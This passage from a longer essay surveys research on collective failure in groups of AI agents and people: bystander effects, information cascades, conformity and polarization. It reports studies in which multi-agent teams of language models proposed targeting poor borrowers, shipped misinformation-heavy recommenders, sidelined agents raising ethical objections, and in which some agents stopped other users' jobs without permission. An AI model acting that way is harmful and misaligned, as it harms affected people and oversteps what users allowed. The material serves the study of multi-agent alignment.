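| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |

The last column rises towards 10 percent (*c*/*b*) but never passes it. So the failure is fairly rare when objecting is a small burden, but adding people makes it more likely.

Unselfish copies would have the same trouble as copies who each want someone else to make the effort. Suppose they share a single goal worth *b*, and each counts the others' wasted effort as a loss too. The best rule they can all follow without conferring maximizes *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ) − *nc*(1 − *q*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b* again. Ten such copies ought to accept the same 8 percent risk that nobody speaks, because having all ten speak would use up the entire benefit. They would do much better to agree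 beforehand on who speaks, because one appointed copy spends the effort *c* only once and always acts if he notices the harm.

### Bystanders in the laboratory and on the street

Social psychologists call the human version *diffusion of responsibility*. Research on it began after newspapers reported in 1964 that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account later researchers have questioned. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) placed students alone in small rooms to discuss their personal problems over an intercom. One of the other speakers, actually a recording, said he was prone to seizures and later began to choke and beg for help.

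Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the man's microphone cut out, about two minutes after the trouble began. The share fell to 62 percent among students who believed there was one other listener, and to 31 percent among those who believed there were four others. The students who stayed in their rooms didn't seem indifferent. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students had never decided against helping and were still torn about what to do. Students in the larger groups also said the other listeners had made no difference to them, so people may be bad at noticing this effect in themselves.

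The victim needs only one listener to help. If each of *n* listeners helps independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. For the percentages above, that chance is 85 percent with one listener, 86 percent with two and 84 percent with five. By the end of the seizure, the extra listeners would have almost exactly made up for each one's reluctance. But help would still have come later, because after 45 seconds about half of the lone listeners had gone for help, while none of those who thought they were one of five had moved.

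Unlike the students, people on a street can see what others are doing. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 90.9 percent of them, at least one bystander tried to calm the situation or help a victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. The odds that someone helped rose by about 10 percent with each additional bystander, whereas the volunteer's dilemma predicts that help becomes less likely as the group grows.

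The footage can't show whether each person was less likely to help than he would have been alone, so it doesn't contradict the intercom experiment. It also came from city centers full of bars, where drink may have made some people bolder. Still, it suggests that a group can avoid the dilemma when the trouble is obvious and everyone can see whether somebody has stepped in. Neither is true for the third-level copies in Hugh's tree, whose questions look ordinary and who can't see one another.

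### The same model, alone and in an organization

Researchers can give the same language model a whole task in one trial and only part of it in another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared, in 12 scenarios, a single agent (a language model that can take actions such as running code) with an "AI organization", a team of agents that communicate and have different roles but a shared goal.

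In ten of the scenarios, the agents were consultants writing a proposal for a client. The researchers based each scenario on conduct for which a US federal agency had penalized a real company. In one, a bank wants to make more money from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers include poor households that keep refinancing. In the other two, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles and had to attract views without spreading misinformation. The other decided, on a limited budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

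AI graders scored each proposal on how well it served the client's business and on its ethics. They graded ethics with a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, so the ethics score measures how well Claude follows its developer's standard. The researchers scored the software by running it, then scaled every score to between 0 and 1.

Organizations built from Claude Opus 4.1 did better for the client than single agents did, but worse on ethics. The bank scenario had one of the widest gaps. According to Shen and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the customers the bank wanted and proposed financial health programs instead. The organization proposed finding zip codes where households earned less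 than $45,000, offering loans there with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing paperwork to defend the practice to regulators.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a very high ethics score, but refusals accounted for only about 22 percent of the gap. On the graders' original seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 without them.

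To check whether the AI graders were just rewarding cautious language, Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters weren't told which system had written each proposal. On the same scale from 0 to 1, their average rating was 0.38 for organizations and 0.72 for single agents. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a somewhat larger gap in the same direction. The human raters were crowdworkers with no special training in ethics, and only one of them read each proposal, so we don't know how closely two raters would have agreed.

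The transcripts show both mechanisms described above. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow roles, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did their part without mentioning any. The same model always brought up ethics when given the whole problem. In one recommender team, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimize misinformation, while another mistakenly wrote a formula that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88 percent of the program's top 50 articles, compared with 20 percent for a single agent's program.

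Agents' objections often had no effect. In the consultancy, agents who were busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics and stopped including the senders in later emails. The agent writing the final proposal therefore heard mostly from agents who had gone along with the request. An organization can carry on without a member who refuses, whereas a client relying on a single agent gets no plan if that agent refuses. Some agents who saw a problem added a caveat to the bad idea instead of rejecting it.

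Reviewers in the software teams tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, even though the agent had written a more balanced method itself.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 randomly chosen consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without. The gap between the organization and the single agent didn't depend strongly on how the agents were organized. The choice of model mattered far more. The table compares Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. Each figure is the organization's score minus the single agent's.

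| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in consulting and sepsis treatment. On the news task, both recommended less misinformation than before, by the same amount, so the gap didn't shrink.

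OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap between single agents and teams. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores whether it worked alone or in a team, so teams had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini often failed to format its emails properly, so its organizations hardly functioned. When the researchers graded these models against OpenAI's own published standard, single agents scored higher than teams in only some of the scenarios. Dividing work among aligned models therefore does not always make the result less aligned, but the experiments do show that a team can behave worse than its members do alone.

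The single agent isn't a perfect standard either. Most of the sepsis programs that Opus 4.5 wrote alone defaulted to treating every patient, which catches every case but ignores the budget. A hospital might reasonably prefer a more selective program. The comparison is most convincing for the bank, because the single agent refused to target poor borrowers and it is hard to imagine it endorsing the organization's plan once it understood that plan.

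### Giving one agent the job of objecting

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause of the gap and tried to remove it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models on the sepsis and news tasks. In their basic team, a project manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coding agents that couldn't message one another.

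The sepsis task had two goals that no program could meet together. A program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to $1,445 even if everyone else was discharged. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

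Newer models did not reliably close the gap. For Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The difference was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's behavior alone nor its teams' results on one task predicted how its teams would do on the other task.

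To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing sick patients, and whether any had then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for the three behaviors reduced this difference to 4 points, so they accounted for about 84 percent of it. Most of the reduction came from whether any agent had tried to fix the problem.

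This is good evidence, but not proof, that diffusion of responsibility matters on the sepsis task. The researchers chose which teams to run but not which agents would test or repair anything, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed. On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16 percent of the gap, which was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Agents there rarely discovered any harm in the first place.

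Srinivasan and colleagues tried many remedies. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably. Having agents review one another's work was also unreliable, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

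Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and also have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both in place, teams of every model matched a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task they came within a few points, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which stayed 8 points behind.

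The volunteer's dilemma predicts some of this. If a manager tells eight coders that they are all responsible, each can still rely on the other seven, but a coder who has the job alone can't assume that someone else is doing it. The document seems to work differently. It barely changed how often agents tested or repaired the program, and the researchers inferred that it made each coder more cautious about its own part. If so, the document restores some of the context lost when work is divided, while the safety lead takes on the responsibility that nobody had, which would explain why the two worked best together.

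A similar remedy for the consultants, an ethics lead with authority over the team but outside the chain of command, raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1 organizations above those of single agents. All of these results come from Claude models and may not carry over to other models.

### When each agent serves someone different

The teams in those experiments worked for a single client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent its own user and had the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams, in 77 scenarios, with one coordinator that served every user. The teams did worse in all four settings, though not with every model and arrangement.

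The clearest case of agents holding back involved the computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a set of jobs overnight, and together the jobs needed more than the budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible value, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Larger teams also had a smaller share of members who did anything at all. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, and with one of OpenAI's models it fell from 82 to 25 percent.

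Similarity between the members may make this worse. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a steeper decline in groups drawn from one family of models than in mixed groups, and discusses this in terms of "architectural kinship". In an HCH tree, every member is a copy of the same person.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually ended with more valuable work done, so a good total can hide the fact that some users hadn't agreed to how their jobs were handled.

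At the clinic, the researchers could check whether agents had failed to learn something or had failed to act on it. Urgent patients needed appointments on a day that was already full, and in half of the scenarios the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time in those scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for Sonnet 5. Missing information was therefore a large part of the problem for Sonnet 5 and a smaller part for Opus 5. With clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on what other callers reported, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent.

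A leader helped in some settings and not in others. In the computing budget setting, adding an agent whose only job was to direct the rest improved Claude teams of every size. When that agent was also told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. In another setting, personal assistants shared a food order or a booking, and one user had made a special request. Allowing only a lead agent to submit the order or booking made almost no difference. Of the Opus 5 runs that had failed before, 47 percent succeeded with a lead, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without one. The agents had been submitting before they read their messages. When the software made them read everything first, 73 percent succeeded.

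These teams are a weaker test of whether a group inherits its members' values, because the agents had different goals from the start. But the teams show that making someone responsible helps only if a lack of responsibility was the problem.

### Mostly collective error

Most of this evidence shows collective error, which the members would fix if they understood it. Srinivasan and colleagues came close to testing this directly when they gave one member, the safety lead, a view of the whole and the power to change it. The team's output moved back to roughly what a single agent would have produced. The rest of the team didn't find a way around the lead, unlike Dr. Lind's hospital, which found a way around its regulator.

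In the organizations that Shen and colleagues built from Opus 4.1, though, most of the mistakes favored the client's profits. Christiano argued that nothing would push a tree's mistakes in one direction without harmful optimization, but the assignment itself can explain this pattern. Every role in the consultancy contributed to the business plan, and none of the narrow roles included looking after the bank's customers. When members attend to one goal and leave the other to somebody else, the group will lean towards the first goal without acquiring a new one.

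The client had asked for profits and the agents had accepted the job, so that lean doesn't amount to an emergent goal. To show an emergent goal, someone would have to block one profitable but harmful plan after another and see whether the organization kept finding new ones even though no member intended it to. There is also little sign of value drift, since the same models behaved well when they worked alone and many objected inside the organization too. Nobody asked the agents afterwards what they thought of the finished proposals, which would have been a simple check on whether the work had changed their standards.

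This verdict fits the treatment of the objectors least well. In a plain case of collective error, the others listen to a member who points out the mistake. Here, the agents who pointed it out received fewer emails, and the others developed the proposal. This could happen without any agent intending it, if each emailed whichever colleagues were being useful. These organizations lasted only a few rounds of email, but one that worked this way for years might also promote the useful colleagues.

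## Cascades and conformity

A safety lead made those coding teams safer partly because one member could then see the whole program. But knowing what colleagues have decided can also make a group's judgments worse. People who judge separately make different mistakes, many of which cancel out. If they can see one another's verdicts, they may all repeat the first mistake.

### Condorcet's judges

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for asking many people. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* sets out the two conditions of Condorcet's theorem. The competence condition is that every voter has the same chance *p* of voting correctly, which is above one half whichever answer is correct. The independence condition is that, whichever answer is correct,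 one voter being right does not change the chance that another is right. If both conditions hold, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

Suppose Dr. Lind's copies have to find out which of two drugs works better. Each copy has treated one patient, and a single patient's progress points to the better drug 70 percent of the time. With three copies, the chance that all are right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 0.441, so the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With 11 copies, the majority is right 92 percent of the time, and with 101 copies, it is right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

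Copies of one person can be independent in this sense, because their evidence comes from different patients. If they all misread the same symptom, they are no longer independent, and extra copies help less. Competence matters too, because if some prejudice of Dr. Lind's lowered each copy's accuracy to 30 percent, the majority of 101 copies would almost always choose the worse drug.

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two conditions are in fundamental tension, and they doubt the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. The tension might arise in the hospital because the obvious way to make each copy more competent is to let her learn from the others, but the more she relies on them, the less her vote adds to theirs.

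### How a wrong cascade starts

An *information cascade* is a run of decisions in which people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can end up in one. In its model, people decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not why.

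In the hospital, the copies choose a drug one at a time. Each can draw on evidence from her own patient and a record of her predecessors' choices. At the start, either drug is equally likely to be the better one.

1. The first copy follows the evidence from her patient, since she has nothing else.
2. The second copy can work out what the first one saw. If her own patient points to the same drug, she chooses it. If not, the two patients cancel out, and she tosses a coin.
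3. If the first two copies chose different drugs, the third learns nothing from them and is in the first copy's position. If they chose the same drug, she follows them, even if her own patient points to the other one. The second copy may only have tossed a coin, but two matching choices still outweigh one contrary patient. The chance that the chosen drug is better is about 57 percent.
4. The fourth copy knows that the third would have followed whatever her patient showed, so the third copy's choice tells her nothing. She has the same information as the third copy had and does the same. So does everyone after her.

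Now suppose that drug A is in fact better. The first two copies both choose A with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2, which is 59.5 percent when *p* is 0.7. They both choose B with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2, or 19.5 percent. In the remaining 21 percent of cases they split, and the next two copies start afresh with the same probabilities. The total chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 × (1 + 0.21 + 0.21² + …), which comes to 0.195/0.79, or about 25 percent. In general it is

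(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

The number of copies hardly matters. After ten copies, the chance that no cascade has started is only about 0.04 percent, and a cascade never ends once it has started.

| Accuracy of one patient's evidence | One copy alone is wrong | A long line of copies settles on the wrong drug | A majority of 101 independent copies is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
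| 70% | 30% | 25% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A thousand copies who watch one another do only slightly better than one copy alone. Yet each copy wants the better drug, reasons correctly and gives her own patient the best available odds. Her choice doesn't help later patients because it adds no evidence to the record. A copy who cared about those patients as much as her own would have some reason to break the pattern sometimes.

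The trouble comes from passing on choices without the evidence behind them. If the record showed how each patient had done, the copies might still start with the wrong drug, but a long enough run of contrary results would make them switch. Hugh's tree has a similar weakness wherever a copy sends up a verdict without the reasons.

The order in which people decide also matters. Bikhchandani and colleagues considered people who decide one after another, where the first person's evidence is slightly better than everyone else's. The second person defers to the first, and so does everyone after, so the whole group relies on one person's evidence. If the first person's evidence is slightly worse, the second person uses her own, and everyone from the third onward is better off. It may therefore be best for the least expert people to decide first. The economists found it hard to imagine this order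 arising by itself, but someone designing a hierarchy of copies could impose it.

Cascades are also fragile. Because everybody knows that a cascade rests on the evidence of one or two people, a public report less informative than a single patient can make the next copy consult her own evidence again. When *p* is 0.75, the chance that the thousandth person is in the correct cascade is 81 percent without public reports. It rises to 86 percent with an average of one report per thousand people, and to 98 percent with an average of ten.

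Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a farming village in New Mexico as a possible example. Hybrid seed corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of the village's 84 growers who used it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 percent in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3 percent, because the villagers had decided the new corn tasted worse.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in a 1997 experiment. They chose one of two urns containing different mixtures of balls, showed each player a ball from it in private, and had the players guess in turn which urn it was. Each player heard the earlier guesses and earned money for guessing correctly. When the early guesses agreed, later players usually followed them, even if their own ball pointed to the other urn. Anderson and Holt concluded that the model did well.

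*Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports another experiment, which tested whether people follow others for the reason the model gives. It found little sign that players combined the evidence by the rules of probability. A much simpler rule, "follow your own signal", explained the data better.

So the 25 percent figure describes ideal reasoners and isn't a forecast about people. Players who trust their own ball too much will guess wrong a little more often, but their guesses still carry information, so the group can recover from a bad start. An AI system trained to weigh evidence perfectly might lose this accidental protection.

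### When seeing other people's estimates helps

In many groups, people see one another's estimates and revise their own, which gives them more information than seeing a string of yes-or-no choices. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. The students estimated quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, answering each question five times. Between rounds, they saw either the group's average, all 12 estimates, or nothing. The researchers paid them for accuracy and gave them no reason to agree with one another.

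Seeing other estimates made the students more confident and their answers much more alike, but it did not significantly improve the group's combined estimate. An official who consulted such a group would find a dozen confident advisers in close agreement, though the truth could easily lie at the edge of their range or outside it.

The individual students may still have become more accurate. For any set of estimates, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their diversity, which is their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose two people guess 80 and 140 when the truth is 100. Their average, 110, has a squared error of 100, which is the average individual squared error of 1,000 minus a diversity of 900. If both move to 110, the average individual squared error falls to 100, but the group's squared error is still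 100. An outsider also can no longer see from their disagreement that the guesses might be wrong.

The Zurich result surprised other researchers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cited earlier evidence that feedback, whether statistics or arguments, makes estimates more accurate. In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola randomly assigned people to different networks. In a decentralized network, where everyone had equal influence, the group's estimate became more accurate as members exchanged information, even though their individual estimates also became more alike. In a centralized network, where one person's estimate reached everybody, the group's estimate was more likely to get worse.

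Equal influence can make a group more accurate because people who are nearly right tend to revise their estimates less. Suppose three people guess 100, 140 and 180, and the truth is 100. Their average is 140. If the first person stays put and the others move halfway to the average, the estimates become 100, 140 and 160, and the average falls to about 133, closer to the truth. When everybody watches one central person, the group improves only if that person pulls it towards the truth.

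This doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because all the students in a Zurich group saw the same information, so none of them was at the center. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the Zurich groups' error did fall a little. Lorenz and colleagues traced this partly to the lopsided estimates. For example, the students' average estimate of the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, because a few of them guessed far too high. The median was 170, and the true number was 198. Students who moved towards the inflated average could therefore bring the typical estimate closer to the truth by accident.

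Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) centered their explanation on this lopsidedness in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants in total. In their model, a group's final estimate is a weighted mix of one influential person's guess and the simple average. If the first guesses are evenly spread around the truth, giving one person extra weight only adds noise. But if a few huge guesses distort the average, a randomly chosen influential person will probably be closer to the truth than the average is. With the murder figures, giving a third of the weight to someone who guessed 170 would lower the estimate from 838 to 615.

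The experiments fit this pattern. Centralized influence reduced the error when the first guesses had a long tail of extreme values, and decentralized influence reduced it when there was no such tail. Almaatouq and colleagues concluded that no structure is best for every task. They also assumed, without measuring it, that any discussion makes influence less equal because some people talk more or give way less.

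All these tasks had correct answers, and the participants had every reason to look for them, so the results concern collective error. To test whether conformity can also override members' preferences, researchers need questions on which the members have a preference.

### A naming game for language models

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had language model agents play a word-matching game. On each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The instructions describe only the current pair's game and don't tell agents to make the whole population agree, but populations nearly always end up using a single word.

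The researchers tested four models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, on 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". All the agents in a population ran on the same model. To simulate large populations, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then drew the agents' choices from these probabilities. Direct runs with the models gave closely matching results.

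Before playing, a model might have a preference between the two words or be neutral. In populations of 24, interaction changed these starting preferences in three ways:

- It amplified them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" settled on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest.
- It created a preference where there was none. Neutral agents choosing between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African".
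- It reversed them. Agents that began with a preference for "straight" over "gay" ended up with "gay".

The reversal can happen because an agent's first choice doesn't show everything about its preferences. After the first encounter, its choices depend on how it responds to its history. A model might start out favoring one word but switch more readily towards the other once it has seen both. In the standard version of the game, agents have a fixed bias, which interaction can only amplify.

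Group size strongly affected which word a population settled on. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", populations of three settled on "African" 60 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for populations of ten, 98 percent for a hundred and 100 percent for a thousand. Llama populations reversed their preference for "straight" only when they had at least six members. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to roughly ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. But large Llama populations never settled on one word for the pairs "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

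In a cascade about drugs, by contrast, chance decides whether the group goes wrong, and a larger group has about the same odds. In a small naming-game population, a few early matches can make either word win, but in a large one these accidents average out, leaving the models' consistent way of responding to history. Interaction then pushes every run in the same direction, even though no single agent started with a preference for it. This is a small counterexample to the idea that if a group's members have no goal, its departures from their preferences will be random.

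However, this counterexample only concerns words. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between what agents prefer at the start and what the population adopts, and they warn that this is not the same as divergence from human values. The agents were assigned to score points, and they did so by agreeing on any word, so in some ways a population that settles on "gay" has inherited its members' aim perfectly. The experiment shows that tests on one agent, or on ten, may not predict what a thousand will do, but it doesn't show that the thousand will do something their designers would regret.

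### Preferences against the majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to values. They used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, most of them political or social, such as rehabilitative or punitive justice, and a few trivial, such as pizza or pasta. In a typical run, 50 agents based on the same model each held one of the two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which one it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer, and earned nothing for agreeing.

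Across nine models, two forces explained most of the behavior. One was a tendency to follow the majority, with strength β. The other was the model's own preference between the two opinions, *h*. Let *m* be the share of agents who support opinion A minus the share who support B, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses A is then

*P*(*m*) = ½{1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that also runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbors and with an outside field.

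Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent chooses A 69 percent of the time. When 95 percent of them support B, it chooses A only 6 percent of the time. A population that starts out mostly in favor of B therefore stays at around 94 percent for B, even though every agent leans towards A. If *h* is 0.3, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 77 percent of the time, and this slightly stronger preference is enough for the population to find its way back to A. The dividing line for β = 2 lies at about 0.27. In general, a population can get stuck if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is less than

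√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The stronger the pull of the majority, the stronger a preference has to be to survive it.

Google's Gemma 3 27B shows both cases. When its agents started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they settled on the first. When 90 percent of them started with the second, almost every run ended with the second. Agents choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always returned to renewable energy, whatever the starting point. Gemma populations could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for the Gemini model and 30 percent for the ChatGPT model. The researchers then tested 20 pairs for each model, starting populations with 95 percent of agents on the disfavored side. The formula correctly separated the populations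 that stayed there from those that recovered.

Outsiders that never change their opinion can also tip a population into a lasting shift. In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back when the 35 were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For some opinions, a number of stubborn agents equal to less than 10 percent of the population was enough to tip it.

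The same S-shaped curve appeared under five wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The boundary shifted with the wording, so a given opinion might get stuck under one prompt and recover under another. In larger groups, preferences tended to weaken while conformity stayed the same or grew. Larger models generally followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

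Each agent in the experiment sees only a list of opinions, with no arguments or consequences to consider, and must answer with a single phrase. The models were mostly small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers turned off or minimized their reasoning. An agent that could think the question through might rely less on the list. "Misaligned" here means only that a population holds the opposite view from the one it would reach from an even start. People disagree about many of these questions, so neither view is clearly the human one.

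### What would undo it

If Dr. Lind's copies have settled on the worse drug because of two unlucky patients, they have made a collective error. They will switch if the hospital publishes a decent trial, no matter how many thousands of them have prescribed the worse drug.

De Marzo and colleagues' populations didn't recover in this way. They stayed on the disfavored side after the stubborn agents left, because by then the majority was keeping them there. New facts might help if they changed the agents' preferences, but the agents weren't missing any fact about which opinion they preferred. This looks like value drift, but only at the level of the population. Since the agents have no memory and their models never changed, each would show its old preference again if the researchers asked it without the list.

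A cascade can also begin over a question of value. Suppose the copies of Hugh can look up how earlier copies weighed costs forty years in the future. A modest copy might take those rulings as evidence of what Hugh would decide after long reflection. The arithmetic is the same as in the drug example, and a ruling that Hugh would reject on reflection could become standing policy because the first two copies happened to lean that way. Outside evidence usually breaks a cascade about facts, but no trial can measure how much a dollar in forty years ought to count. The closest substitute for such evidence is for Hugh to think about the question at length without seeing the precedents.

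That suggests a fairly easy precaution: collect each member's answer before that member sees anyone else's. If the private answers differ from the group's position, the members' values have survived and the group can return to them. The precaution fails if the members have come to believe what the group believes, which can happen to people who have spent an hour arguing with one another. It couldn't happen to De Marzo and colleagues' agents, because they forgot everything between questions.

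## Discussion and the polarization of values

A copy of Dr. Lind who joins a cascade still has her own evidence, and she will report it if someone asks her privately. Discussion can change even her private answer. *Group polarization* is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, the legal scholar Sunstein (1999) called it a "striking empirical regularity" that affects individual members as well as the group's joint decision.

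Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported a classic demonstration of polarization in 1969. French secondary-school students rated statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans, discussed them in small groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them again alone. The students began with a mild liking for de Gaulle and a mild dislike of Americans, and both attitudes were stronger after the discussion, even in the individual ratings. The average shifts were well under one point on a seven-point scale. Nobody had given the students new information about de Gaulle, so the shifts came from their influence on one another.

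### Arguments and appearances

One explanation is that the group's pool of arguments is one-sided. Suppose three copies of Dr. Lind, who have worked in different departments, discuss whether the hospital should send patients home sooner. Each knows two arguments for the change and one against it, all equally strong. If a copy's support equals the share of her arguments that favor the change, each starts at 67 percent.

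Now suppose the copies know six different arguments for between them, but all know the same argument against. After a full discussion, each copy knows six arguments for and one against, so her support rises to 6/7, or 86 percent. Nobody has pressured anyone, and each copy has responded sensibly to what she heard. If their arguments against had also been different, each would have ended with six for and three against, and stayed at 67 percent. If they had all known the same two arguments for but three different ones against, their support would have fallen to 2/5, or 40 percent. The result depends on which arguments are new to the listeners. When a group leans one way, most of the new arguments usually support that side.

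The other explanation is *social comparison*. People like to see themselves, and to be seen, as at least as committed as their peers to whatever the group admires, so their positions can shift even if no one offers an argument. Someone who thinks she is unusually concerned about the climate may discover that everyone in the room is equally concerned, and take a stronger position to keep her standing.

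Psychologists tested the two explanations by letting people either hear arguments without learning who held which view or learn others' views without hearing arguments. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found evidence for both explanations, with arguments generally having the larger effect. Copies of Dr. Lind might care less than strangers about impressing one another, but one-sided arguments could still make their views more extreme.

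### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), 63 Colorado citizens met in groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups were from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others were from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. For example, the liberals already favored a treaty to control global warming and came to favor it more strongly, while the conservatives went from roughly neutral to strongly opposed.

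Members also became more alike within their groups. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) reported in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform. People who were only going along with the group could have returned to their old opinions on an anonymous form, so this looks like a change in what members favored. The result doesn't show how long the change lasted.

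If one tree of copies had started in each city, an overseer checking either tree would have found members who sincerely agreed with that tree's conclusions. The overseer would have noticed a problem only by comparing the two trees.

### America in One Room

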